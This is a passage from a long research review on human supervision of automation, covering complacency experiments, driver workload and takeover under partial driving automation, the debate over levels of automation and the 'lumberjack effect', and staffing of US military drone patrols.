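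The 1992 report describes an experiment with 24 adults who did three tasks in separate windows on a screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level. The computer did most of the third task, which was to monitor four meters whose pointers moved constantly. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer's movements shifted away from the middle of its scale. If the computer detected this malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the shift and press the right key.

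The experimenters varied how many malfunctions the computer caught:

- With constant high reliability, it caught 14 of 16 in every block, or 87.5%.
- With constant low reliability, it caught 9 of 16 in every block, or 56.25%.
- With variable reliability, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would monitor the meters. They also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch what it missed. Each participant completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions. In the last two blocks, the experimenters switched the automation off and left it off to simulate a total failure.

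People with variable automation soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed, while those with constant automation continued to catch far fewer. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in all eleven that followed. According to the 1993 article, a substantial gap appeared at about 20 minutes. When the automation stopped altogether, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

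Both groups had the same average number of failures, so that does not explain the gap. The variable group had not neglected the other tasks either, since both groups did equally well with the joystick and the fuel. Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result using the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first use it, and that this attitude strengthens each time the device behaves in the same way. Such an attitude is less likely to form when the automation's reliability keeps changing.

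Combined scores can hide this problem. When the computer catches 14 malfunctions out of 16, the person and computer together score 87.5% even if the person never looks at the meters. If the person catches one of the remaining two, the combined score is about 94%. A manager who sees only combined scores may not realise how little the person contributes until the automation fails and the person has to find all 16.

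### Several tasks at once, and whether to check less

In their other experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues made watching the meters the only task. People were then very efficient at catching the malfunctions that the automation missed, whether its reliability was constant or variable. They had nothing else to look at, whereas with three tasks, every glance at the meters took time away from the joystick and fuel tasks, which the experimenters had told them to concentrate on.

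The constant group's low detection rate doesn't show whether they were complacent or just saving effort, because it doesn't establish how much checking the computer's reliability warranted. Suppose someone looks at the meters at regular intervals and always recognises a malfunction on seeing one. Each malfunction lasts ten seconds, so looking every ten seconds catches them all and looking every thirty seconds catches a third. With the more reliable computer, looking every ten seconds takes 60 looks to find two malfunctions. Looking every thirty seconds takes only 20 looks but misses one or two. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on how serious it is to miss a malfunction.

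*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns such costs to people's checking in a simulation of this kind. In the model, the best way to check was the same however reliable the automation was. The ten-second limit may be part of the reason, since a person who wants to catch every missed malfunction has to look just as often even when they are rare. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation checked less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

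In the 1992 experiment, people whose automation had constant low reliability had to find seven malfunctions in each block and those with constant high reliability only two, yet their detection rates did not differ significantly. This is hard to explain if people were weighing the effort of checking against the harm of missing a malfunction, because they should then have checked more often when there were more to find. However, if the experimenters divided the 24 people equally, each of these subgroups had only six, and a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The experiment gives good evidence that people catch fewer failures when the automation's reliability stays constant, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to check it less.

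### Going back to manual control

The 1992 report also describes a test of how well people perform a task when they take it back from automation. Another 24 people did the three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again, and repeated the sequence four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance after people returned to manual control. Automating one task also improved performance on some of the others, although the benefit shrank with practice.

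This does not contradict Bainbridge, who was concerned with skills unused for far longer than ten minutes. The handovers also came on schedule rather than in an emergency, and the experimenters averaged performance over ten-minute blocks. The ten seconds after a handover make up less than 2% of a block, so even a dangerous mistake in those seconds might barely affect the average.

In a car, the main concern is how many seconds the driver needs to take back control, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres each second. To measure this takeover time, researchers have to decide which event counts as having control. The driver's hands may return to the wheel before the eyes return to the road, and the driver may begin to steer before understanding what the surrounding cars are doing. If a driver takes two seconds to grasp the wheel and another six to understand the traffic,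 the car travels about 170 metres in those six seconds while the driver is physically in control but doesn't know what to do. A study that measures only until the first touch of the wheel would report a takeover time of two seconds.

Anything that keeps the driver from following the traffic is likely to add to the later part of this delay. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, found that situation awareness under automation depended on what drivers did while automation was on. Drivers who were motivated or told to look for objects around them could be more aware than when driving by hand, while those who took up other activities were less aware. By this evidence, automation lets drivers lose track of the road but does not in itself make them do so. Someone steering by hand has less opportunity to lose track,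 because they have to look at the road and make corrections at least every three seconds.

### Workload when the car drives and when the driver must watch

De Winter and colleagues also combined workload ratings from 32 studies, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car in front), and 22.7 when the car handled both speed and steering. In 12 studies where drivers had a task on an in-car screen, they completed 12% more of it with adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and 161% more than when driving manually if the car also steered.

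These figures suggest that automation halves the work of driving. But many of the systems that steered did not require the driver to watch the road all the time, and a level 2 system on SAE's scale does. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies of level 2 driving with 1,482 participants. About half the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

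To combine different measures, they divided the difference between automated and manual driving by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means more of the item under partial automation.

| What the studies measured | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
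| Workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload, drivers' ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload, bodily signals | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload, performance on a second task | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Activities unrelated to driving | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |

Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in workload in the combined evidence. The car took over steering and speed, but the driver had to supervise it. Drivers also looked away from the road more often or for longer. This is a problem for anyone hoping to save labour with a level 2 system, because drivers paid less attention to the road and there is no sign that their mental effort fell.

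Vasta and Biondi suggest that some drivers look for other things to do when supervision bores them. This seems to conflict with the finding that workload stays the same, unless these other activities bring drivers' workload back to its usual level.

### Where the driving studies disagree

Studies have reached opposite conclusions about workload, and in one study different measures conflicted for the same drivers. Stapel and colleagues tested 16 drivers on the road. Those experienced with automation rated their workload lower when it was on, but reaction times on a second task were slower, which usually indicates a higher workload. Heart rate did not change.

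In the usual reaction-time test, the driver responds to a light, sound or vibration that comes every three to five seconds. A slow response may mean that driving is taking up the driver's attention, or that the driver has stopped paying attention to anything in particular. Vasta and Biondi therefore advise against using reaction times alone to measure workload.

The ratings varied more from study to study than chance would explain. Vasta and Biondi traced part of this variation to whether drivers had an additional task. In studies that gave them one in both conditions, drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding, with a difference of 0.58. In studies without one, the difference was close to zero. Drivers therefore notice much relief from automation only when they are also trying to do something else.

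The evidence on side activities is weaker than the average in the table suggests. Three samples tested in simulators showed a large increase of 0.76, but seven tested on the road showed an increase of only 0.11, which was not statistically significant. People may behave differently when a crash can't hurt them. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies without a clear effect on side activities or workload were less likely to be published. Their finding on looking away is the firmest, because it held both on the road and in simulators and they found no such signs for it.

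In one study, drivers experienced with level 2 systems spent more time on an additional task while the system was on than drivers new to such systems did. Tests on people new to the automation could therefore underestimate how much its regular users look away.

### Alerts and driver monitoring

Car makers mostly tell drivers to pay attention and warn them when they seem inattentive. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, compared seven level 2 systems on sale around 2017. Most inferred attention from signs of steering, such as the driver's touch on the wheel or the car's position in its lane. Only the General Motors system used a camera facing the driver.

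Tesla's system had the most stages of warning. It first displayed a message to hold the wheel, and two seconds later the edge of the display began to pulse. The first beeps came 15 seconds after the message, by which time a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour has covered over 400 metres. More beeps came at 25 seconds. At 30 seconds the system instructed the driver to steer manually and the car began to slow down, and at 37 seconds its hazard lights came on. A driver could avoid the warnings by holding the wheel while looking at a phone, but would get one while watching the road closely with both hands off the wheel.

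A camera measures something closer to attention, but its designer still has to decide how readily it should sound an alert. Berry and Czarnecki, at the University of Waterloo, point out that the software must trade false alarms against missed inattention. Suppose a driver is inattentive for 5 minutes out of 100. A system that catches 90% of those minutes but also sounds in 5% of the attentive ones will alert correctly in 4.5 minutes and falsely in 4.75. Requiring stronger evidence before each alert might cut the false alerts to about one minute but miss another minute of inattention. A driver who learns that about half the alerts are false may start to ignore them.

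Cabrall and colleagues sorted recommendations from influential research on supervision into six groups. About 70% or more of the studies recommended helping people understand the automation or make better use of information from their surroundings. About half recommended reducing the amount of supervision, and about half recommended training, selection or rewards. Fewer than about 5% recommended avoiding the supervisory role altogether. These percentages show how often researchers recommended each remedy, not how well it works.

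### Planted faults and clearer displays

Since people miss rare signals, one remedy is to make signals more frequent, and vigilance research gives this some support. People are better at detecting frequent signals, and several studies in the National Academies review found that people who trained with frequent signals kept doing better even after signals became rare. The complacency experiment also suggests that supervisors stay more alert when the automation's behavior varies.

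Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted faults also take time to find. If a machine fails once in 1,000 hours and its owner plants one fault an hour, the supervisor will deal with about 1,000 planted faults for each real one. At 12 seconds each, that is more than three hours of work per real fault. This may be worthwhile for protecting a chemical plant, but not for finding a misplaced file.

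Displays can help a supervisor judge what the automation is doing. Bainbridge suggested showing the target for each reading next to its current value, so that the operator can see a deviation without remembering the right number. But if a computer can work out the target at every moment, it can also compare the reading with that target and sound an alarm. Operators who never expect a deviation will not watch the display. Vigilance studies also support using an alarm, since people generally detect sounds more reliably than visual signals, and detect the two together more reliably still.

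Checking a computer's reasoning is harder. Bainbridge argued that if operators must follow its decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Checking can also add to the operator's work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and then had to check the computer's as well.

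### Frequent faults and short sessions

Mackworth's observers had 36 skips an hour to find. In the complacency experiment, the computer missed 12 or 42 malfunctions an hour. Experimenters need rates like these because they can't calculate a detection rate from one event. If a machine fails once in 1,000 hours, observing 20 failures takes 20,000 hours, or about ten working years.

People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, so detection rates from such sessions probably overstate how well people would monitor reliable equipment, by an unknown amount. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, but the best automation in their experiment caught only 87.5% of malfunctions. Their comparison between constant and variable reliability is more trustworthy than any prediction of the share of failures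 an airline pilot would catch.

Low stakes could bias the results in the other direction, since a missed pointer harms nobody and a volunteer may not try as hard as a professional. But the wartime radar observers had strong reasons to stay alert and still got worse. Sessions of an hour or two also can't test Bainbridge's argument about the skills people forget over months or years.

Some of the driving studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed lasted much longer. Noble and colleagues recorded 19 drivers for up to a year and found that they looked away more and were more likely to browse on their phones when the automation was on. Dunn and colleagues collected at least a year of data from two groups. Drivers in one group looked away more and did more visual or manual side activities with the automation on, but the other group showed no such difference. Recordings like these show how drivers'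 habits develop with regular use. Researchers can't stage a dangerous failure on a public road, though, so these studies don't measure how well drivers would take back control in one.

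## Experiments that compare levels of automation

Most of the experiments on complacency and takeover compared automation with manual work, or more reliable automation with less reliable automation. A designer choosing a level also needs to know whether more automation makes a failure worse. Christopher Wickens, who co-wrote the four-stage model, argues that it does. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), he compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. In this "lumberjack effect", a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but reduces operators' situation awareness and worsens their performance when the automation fails.

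### Two early experiments

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored expert knowledge, and then made the system fail. People who had relied on it took longer to make decisions afterwards, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept, and the results favoured intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who plan a route themselves have to think about the alternatives, but they can skip this step when they accept a recommended route.

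Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment tested all ten levels of their own scale. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), which appears to be an early report of the same experiment, describes the task. Thirty university students watched boxes of different sizes and colours move toward the centre of a screen at different speeds. They were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalized for any that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

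Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed control to the student three times, at random moments, for one minute each. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times to test the student's situation awareness.

Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions themselves and the computer helped to carry them out. At levels 2 and 3, where the computer only helps with monitoring and does some or all of the implementing, they did considerably better than under manual control. They also did better than at levels that added help with strategy. Students did worse when they and the computer both generated options, which Kaber and Endsley put down to possible overload. Whether the person or the computer selected the option made no significant difference.

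However, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that people recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been implementing the actions. The help that most improved routine work was therefore also the most harmful to lose, as the lumberjack effect predicts. But situation awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer selected the option, which does not fit the navigation experiment's explanation that passively accepting a decision lowers awareness.

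The experiment was small for the number of levels it compared. If Endsley and Kaber spread the 120 trials evenly, each level had 12 trials and only 18 minutes of simulated failure. The failures were also easy to notice, since the student had to do everything by hand for a minute. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice that a working computer was making bad choices.

### Turning 18 experiments into ranks

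In 2014, Wickens and three colleagues published the meta-analysis of 18 experiments that he later cited in defence of levels of automation. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, on tasks ranging from detecting faults to controlling air traffic. The experimenters measured performance in seconds, errors and many other units, so Wickens and his colleagues converted the results to ranks to combine them.

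The designs within each experiment were first ranked by degree of automation, with manual work at 0. None of the experiments compared a high level at an early stage with a low level at a later stage, so every design had a clear rank.

They then sorted the results into six measures, including routine performance, failure performance, workload ratings and situation awareness. Failure performance was how well people did a task by hand after the automation had broken down completely. Situation awareness included scores from questionnaires and tests such as SAGAT, as well as errors such as following wrong advice.

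Next, they ranked the designs on each measure. Two designs got different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise they tied. The meta-analysts compared this ranking with the ranking by automation using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It looks at every pair of designs and asks whether the one with more automation also ranks higher on the measure. A version that allows for ties is

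τ = (A − D) / √(P × Q)

where A is the number of pairs in which the two rankings agree, D is the number in which they disagree, P is the number of pairs not tied on automation, and Q is the number not tied on the measure.

Suppose an experiment compares three designs, and people perform significantly better with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. In two of the three pairs, people perform better with the more automated design, and the third pair is tied on performance. Tau is therefore 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

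Finally, they averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Failure performance | 9 | −0.34 | Yes |
| Second task, routine conditions | 8 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Second task, after a failure | 3 | 0 | No |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | No |
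| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Yes |

The best-supported result is that more automation improves routine performance. Only one of the 16 experiments found worse routine performance with more automation, and three found no relationship. The evidence that more automation reduces situation awareness and worsens performance when the automation fails is weaker. In one-sided tests for a decline, the p-values were about 0.03 for failure performance and just under 0.05 for situation awareness. A two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, would double both and put them above the usual 0.05 threshold.

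Workload ratings fell as automation increased in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four. Endsley and Kaber's experiment counted as one of the two in which workload rose, with a tau of 0.80, although they had reported lower workload when the computer selected the option. Both results could be true, because the computer's role in selecting options does not increase steadily across their ten levels. But if the positive sign is a mistake, correcting it would change the average tau from −0.24 to −0.38.

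### What the ranks leave out

The meta-analysts used ranks because few of the original articles reported the size of their effects. An experiment in which more automation delays recovery by two seconds can therefore count as much as one in which the delay is two minutes. An experiment with two designs can score only −1, 0 or 1. Each experiment also has the same weight in the average, however many people took part.

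Small experiments often miss real differences, and treating those non-significant results as ties pulls the average toward zero. A tau of 0 may mean that automation made no difference or that the researchers tested too few people to detect one. The meta-analysts acknowledged that their method might have underestimated the trends for this reason.

The averages therefore indicate a direction but not an amount. An average of −0.34 doesn't mean that failure performance falls by a third.

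### The step from analysis to choice

The meta-analysts also looked for a point on the scale where the harms become more serious. They selected six experiments that compared automation for gathering or analysing information with automation for choosing or carrying out actions. The average tau in these six was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for failure performance. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the computer takes over some or all of the choice of action.

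They explained this with the generation effect, the finding from memory research that people remember things better if they produce them themselves. An operator who chooses each action has to keep track of the situation, which helps when the automation stops. They therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if returning to manual control is a serious concern. They also doubted the rule that medium levels are best, because risk seemed to rise with each level and they found no level below which it disappeared.

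The figure of −0.90 rests on only two of the six experiments, the ones that measured performance after a complete breakdown. Their taus were −0.82 and −1, and both came from teams that included two of the meta-analysts. Without them, the average for failure performance weakens from −0.34 to −0.17 across the remaining seven experiments. Endsley and Kaber's finding that awareness was higher when the computer selected the option also counts against the threshold. It is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence is too weak for designers to treat it as an established boundary.

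### Experiments with professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning based their 2018 case against levels of automation partly on the four experiments whose participants were not students. Calhoun and colleagues asked military personnel to plan drone routes, which was not their speciality, and Cummings and Mitchell used the drone simulation described earlier. Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers with an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft, and Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots in a full simulator.

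Jamieson and Skraaning also had results from nuclear plant simulators. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, described a 2002 experiment at the French electricity company EDF that automated operating procedures to different degrees. The next table gives its results alongside those of the four earlier experiments. A dash means the experiment supplied no figure.

| Participants | Routine performance | Failure performance | Workload ratings | Situation awareness |
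|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel planning drone routes | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel supervising armed drones | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – | – |
| EDF participants | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows little sign of a trade-off, but it is weak evidence against one. Calhoun and colleagues tested only six people, and Cummings and Mitchell had three per display, so both studies could easily have missed real effects where the table shows zeros. Only the controllers and the EDF participants have a figure for failure performance. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists the EDF participants as licensed operators, but elsewhere in the same talk they say that most were engineers. These participants also worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the automated procedures.

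The results for the controllers and pilots are also less clear than their entries suggest. Endsley later pointed out that the controllers did significantly better with the aid than without it in normal conditions, and that they tended to do worse with it when it was unreliable, though not significantly. The meta-analysts had cited the pilots as an example of the trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance when the automation failed. The pilots have no failure score, probably because their aid gave wrong information instead of breaking down completely.

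Two other nuclear studies in the talk show how hard it is to study levels of automation in a realistic plant. In 1998, specialists classified six simulator scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the classification by counting how often the automatic devices acted, how long they were active and how often operators took over from them manually. Depending on the formula they used, they could justify almost any classification. In a 2009 study, automation ran a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the researchers searched the records for moments when operators lost track of what was happening. They found 17 probable cases, but after specialists reviewed these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The study had no condition with less automation for comparison.

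### The stuck valve

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a more demanding test of the lumberjack effect, with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. The data came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through each procedure step by step. Each crew worked once by hand and once at each of three degrees of automation.

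A scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system. For about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the relief valves responded. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate block valve.

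A new disturbance then occurred, such as a steam leak or the loss of a cooling pump, and later the reactor shut down automatically. Both events put the relief system back into use, so the crew had to close the block valve quickly each time to avoid losing coolant. The researchers randomly assigned four versions of the scenario, with different valves and disturbances, to the four conditions.

More automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But operators reported more difficulty working with the automation and staying involved as the degree of automation increased. The effect sizes, which roughly indicate how much of the variation automation explained, were 0.41 for difficulty working with the automation, 0.20 for difficulty staying involved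 and 0.30 for situation awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. They gave little weight to the operators' ratings because performance had not changed.

### Whether the automation failed

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They acknowledged that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, but did not accept that the nuclear experiment had tested its predictions.

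Their main objection was that the broken valve was part of the plant, and the procedure system never failed. A fair test would have switched the procedure system off or made it recommend a wrong step. An aid that keeps working while the crew deals with a broken valve might well help more at a higher degree of automation, so it would not be surprising to find no harm.

The distinction between routine and failure performance is uncertain even in Jamieson and Skraaning's own work. They listed the crews' task performance in this experiment under routine performance in a 2018 table, but called it failure performance in 2020. The classification matters because the lumberjack effect predicts that more automation improves routine performance and worsens failure performance. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment had no separate measure of routine performance, so it could not show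 whether routine performance improved as failure performance worsened.

The disagreement over situation awareness was about what the crews' answers measured. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant readings, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The test may therefore measure general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of its current state. The researchers had chosen it because it did not interrupt the crews and because it was inspired by an earlier eye-movement measure that agreed moderately well with a test that froze the simulator.

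Wickens and colleagues also argued that eight crews might be too few. With eight crews, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if that difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between crews, well above the 0.8 that counts as large. More automation could therefore cause a large loss of performance without producing a statistically significant result.

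In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. They had added two scenarios from the same series of experiments, which gave the analysis more statistical power, and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect less likely, but not a moderate one, which could still matter in an emergency.

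Their reply on the operators' ratings is less convincing. They were right that people can dislike unfamiliar automation without performing worse with it. But the operators were directly rating the problem that the lumberjack effect describes, and their ratings showed clear trends in the predicted direction. They may have compensated by working harder or paying closer attention. That would protect their performance in a short test but might be hard to sustain over months of shifts.

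### The 2024 exchange

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation incidents to argue that the usual definition of automation failure was too narrow. Experimenters mostly study what Skraaning and Jamieson call elementary failures, in which a function stops working or gives wrong results because of a fault in the automation itself. A systemic failure comes from the way the automation is connected to other parts of the system. For example, a faulty sensor may cause a working autopilot to take the wrong action. Skraaning and Jamieson also counted breakdowns in the interaction between person and machine as failures, such as when the automation enters a mode that its operator cannot see.

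By this definition, the stuck valve was an automation failure because it stopped the procedure system from doing its job. Endsley, one of 15 authors or teams who wrote commentaries, agreed that the valve represented many real failures. This weakened the main objection of Wickens and colleagues, although Endsley supported their other four objections.

Endsley added that the crews had probably come to expect a fault after the first scenario, since every scenario had a stuck valve. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions and that crews had not simply learned the solution. Some never found the block valve, and others found it at different points. Random order keeps practice from consistently favouring one condition, but it doesn't make the later faults unexpected. If only each crew's first scenario counts as a surprise, there are about two crews per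 condition.

Endsley also disagreed with Skraaning and Jamieson about how busy the crews had been. Endsley argued that working through a checklist with no competing tasks is unlikely to make operators lose track of the plant, and that a clear display might have protected them further. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews had to watch for other changes in the plant and deal with several problems at once. They also argued that because the lumberjack effect had been presented as a general rule, its defenders could not dismiss a negative result by citing conditions the rule doesn't mention.

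Endsley answered that more automation tends to make serious failures of supervision more likely, but need not do so in every experiment, so a few studies without an effect can't disprove it. This is statistically sound, but it makes the effect less useful to designers. If the outcome depends on the display, the training and the other tasks, designers can't predict what will happen in a particular control room from the level of automation alone.

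As evidence from outside the laboratory, Endsley cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and judged that 58% involved a loss of situation awareness or pilots who were out of touch with the controls. These cases show that experienced crews can lose track of automation, but not that higher levels of automation make this more common, because the list has no figures for flights that ended safely or for similar aircraft with less automation.

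Endsley also objected that Skraaning and Jamieson's classification mixed causes with effects, and that nobody had shown that people respond differently to different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson said they had meant the classification as a source of realistic scenarios for experiments. They agreed that the evidence was missing and said experiments at Halden were examining how operators respond to systemic failures.

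No commentator argued that the kinds of failure experimenters normally use are realistic. Kanaan and Donmez had reviewed research on driving automation and matched 93 studies to the new classification. In 82 of them, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode, and only two involved a systemic failure. Another commentator pointed out that participants usually face a fixed number of failures at random moments. Pilots and military operators can often learn when their automation is likely to have trouble, such as in bad weather, and watch it more closely then. Participants can't use that knowledge when failures are random.

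### What a level predicts, and for whom

The evidence is strongest for people who learn a fairly simple task in a few hours. For them, a designer can expect more automation to improve routine performance while the system works properly. More automation will probably also make it harder for them to take back the task after a complete breakdown, although the evidence for this comes from only nine experiments with mixed results. The designer cannot predict workload from the level of automation with much confidence. A designer of a warehouse system for temporary staff could reasonably start from these expectations.

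The level of automation predicts much less about the performance of licensed operators, pilots and controllers. Their routine performance improved in some experiments but not in others. The few measurements of their performance when the automation failed show no significant effect, but most of the experiments were too small to rule one out. The designer of a nuclear plant therefore has no good reason to assume either that the crew will lose track of a highly automated system or that their experience will prevent it.

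Even where the direction of the effects is fairly clear, a designer needs to know their size to decide whether a higher level is worthwhile. For example, a higher level that saves a crew one minute an hour but adds 20 minutes to the recovery from each failure saves time overall only if failures are more than 20 hours apart on average. If the delay could destroy equipment, failures would have to be much rarer. A rank correlation doesn't provide the minutes saved, the minutes lost or the failure rate.

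To get these numbers, the designer has to test the planned system with the people who will use it, and the tests have to include wrong advice and faulty sensors as well as complete breakdowns. Such tests are expensive for complex work. Detecting a medium-sized difference between two levels with 80% power would take about 34 crews, each working at both levels, which is more than four times as many as in the Halden experiment.

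## Staffing records of drones and driverless cars in service

Organisations that run uncrewed vehicles have records of how many people they pay to do it. These records cover months or years of real work, so they include things that a short experiment misses, such as night shifts, holidays and training. The US military has published fairly detailed figures for its drones. Driverless taxi companies have published far fewer, mostly in letters that a US senator requested in 2026.

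### Ten pilots for one seat

The US Air Force counts its drone operations in combat air patrols, each of which keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock. Two people at a time operate an armed Predator or Reaper drone: a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras and other sensors. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) reports that the Air Force assigned ten pilots and ten sensor operators to each patrol. For the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, the ratio was 15 to 1.

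A week has 168 hours, so five pilots who each spent 34 hours a week at the controls could fill one seat. Norton attributes the higher number to leave, days off, administrative duties and further military education. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Air Force* (2014) that the crew ratio the Air Force set for some units in 2008 was too low to cover all their tasks, and that the Air Force was operating below even that ratio. In November 2015 the Air Force made ten crews per patrol the minimum.

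Pilots and sensor operators are a small part of the staff needed for a drone patrol. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes an Air Force spokesman's figures of about 170 people for a Predator or Reaper patrol and about 260 for a Global Hawk patrol. The U.S. Air Force's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* gives a figure of nearly 200 for each patrol. The jobs listed in a Guardian graphic, *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015), include ten pilots, ten sensor operators, ten mission coordinators, four more pilots and four more sensor operators for take-off and landing, 55 maintenance workers at the launch site, and a crew of 30 for the video.

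About 160 of the 260 people who staff a Global Hawk patrol are analysts who interpret its images and do not supervise the aircraft. Someone would have to interpret the same images if a crewed aircraft had taken them, so counting the analysts as supervisors would more than double the apparent number of people supervising the drone.

### Why an uncrewed aircraft can need more people

Long flights are one reason a drone patrol needs so many crews. A drone can stay up for more than 20 hours because its crews work in shifts on the ground, whereas a crewed aircraft lands when its crew is tired. Norton compares the drone's 20 pilots and sensor operators with the 14 people aboard an AC-130H gunship and the 21 to 34 aboard a JSTARS surveillance aircraft. This comparison understates the drone's advantage because the crewed aircraft spend much less time in the air. If the Air Force also wanted ten crews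 for each gunship patrol, it would need 140 people.

Long-distance drone missions use two crews. A team near the area of operations handles take-off and landing, and a team in the United States flies the mission by satellite link. This keeps most of the crew at home, but both teams need pilots and control stations.

The aircraft also did less by themselves than those in the fan-out experiments. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed experiments in which one person could control roughly five to twelve highly automated vehicles, when a single Predator needed a crew of two. The Army's Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, takes off and lands automatically, which Norton says reduces the number of operators needed for those phases.

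An Army company with 10 to 12 Gray Eagles has about 128 people, including maintenance workers, or 11 to 13 per aircraft. The Air Force counts 170 people per patrol, and the Guardian's graphic shows four aircraft behind each patrol, or about 43 people per aircraft. Automatic landing alone cannot explain the remaining gap, because the Army company also deploys as a whole, without spare crews to rotate in, and often relies on analysts elsewhere.

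Drones can cost less than crewed aircraft even when they need more people. The Congressional Budget Office found in *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* that surveillance drones flew about twice as many hours a year as crewed surveillance aircraft and cost less per flying hour, although they were destroyed at a considerably higher rate. The Global Hawk's recurring costs per flying hour were 38% lower than those of the Navy's crewed P-8, or 17% lower when the price of the aircraft was included. Drone pilots also cost less to train. Norton puts the cost of their undergraduate course at about $70,000, compared with nearly $1.5 million for a fighter pilot's.

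### Fatigue among drone crews

The Air Force has often had fewer people than its planned ratio of ten crews per patrol requires. GAO's *Air Force Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Aircrew Staffing and Support* (2020) reports that in September 2019 the Air Force had 1,320 of its 1,652 authorised drone pilots and 919 of its 1,277 authorised sensor operators. If the shortage were spread evenly, a patrol planned for ten pilots would have eight.

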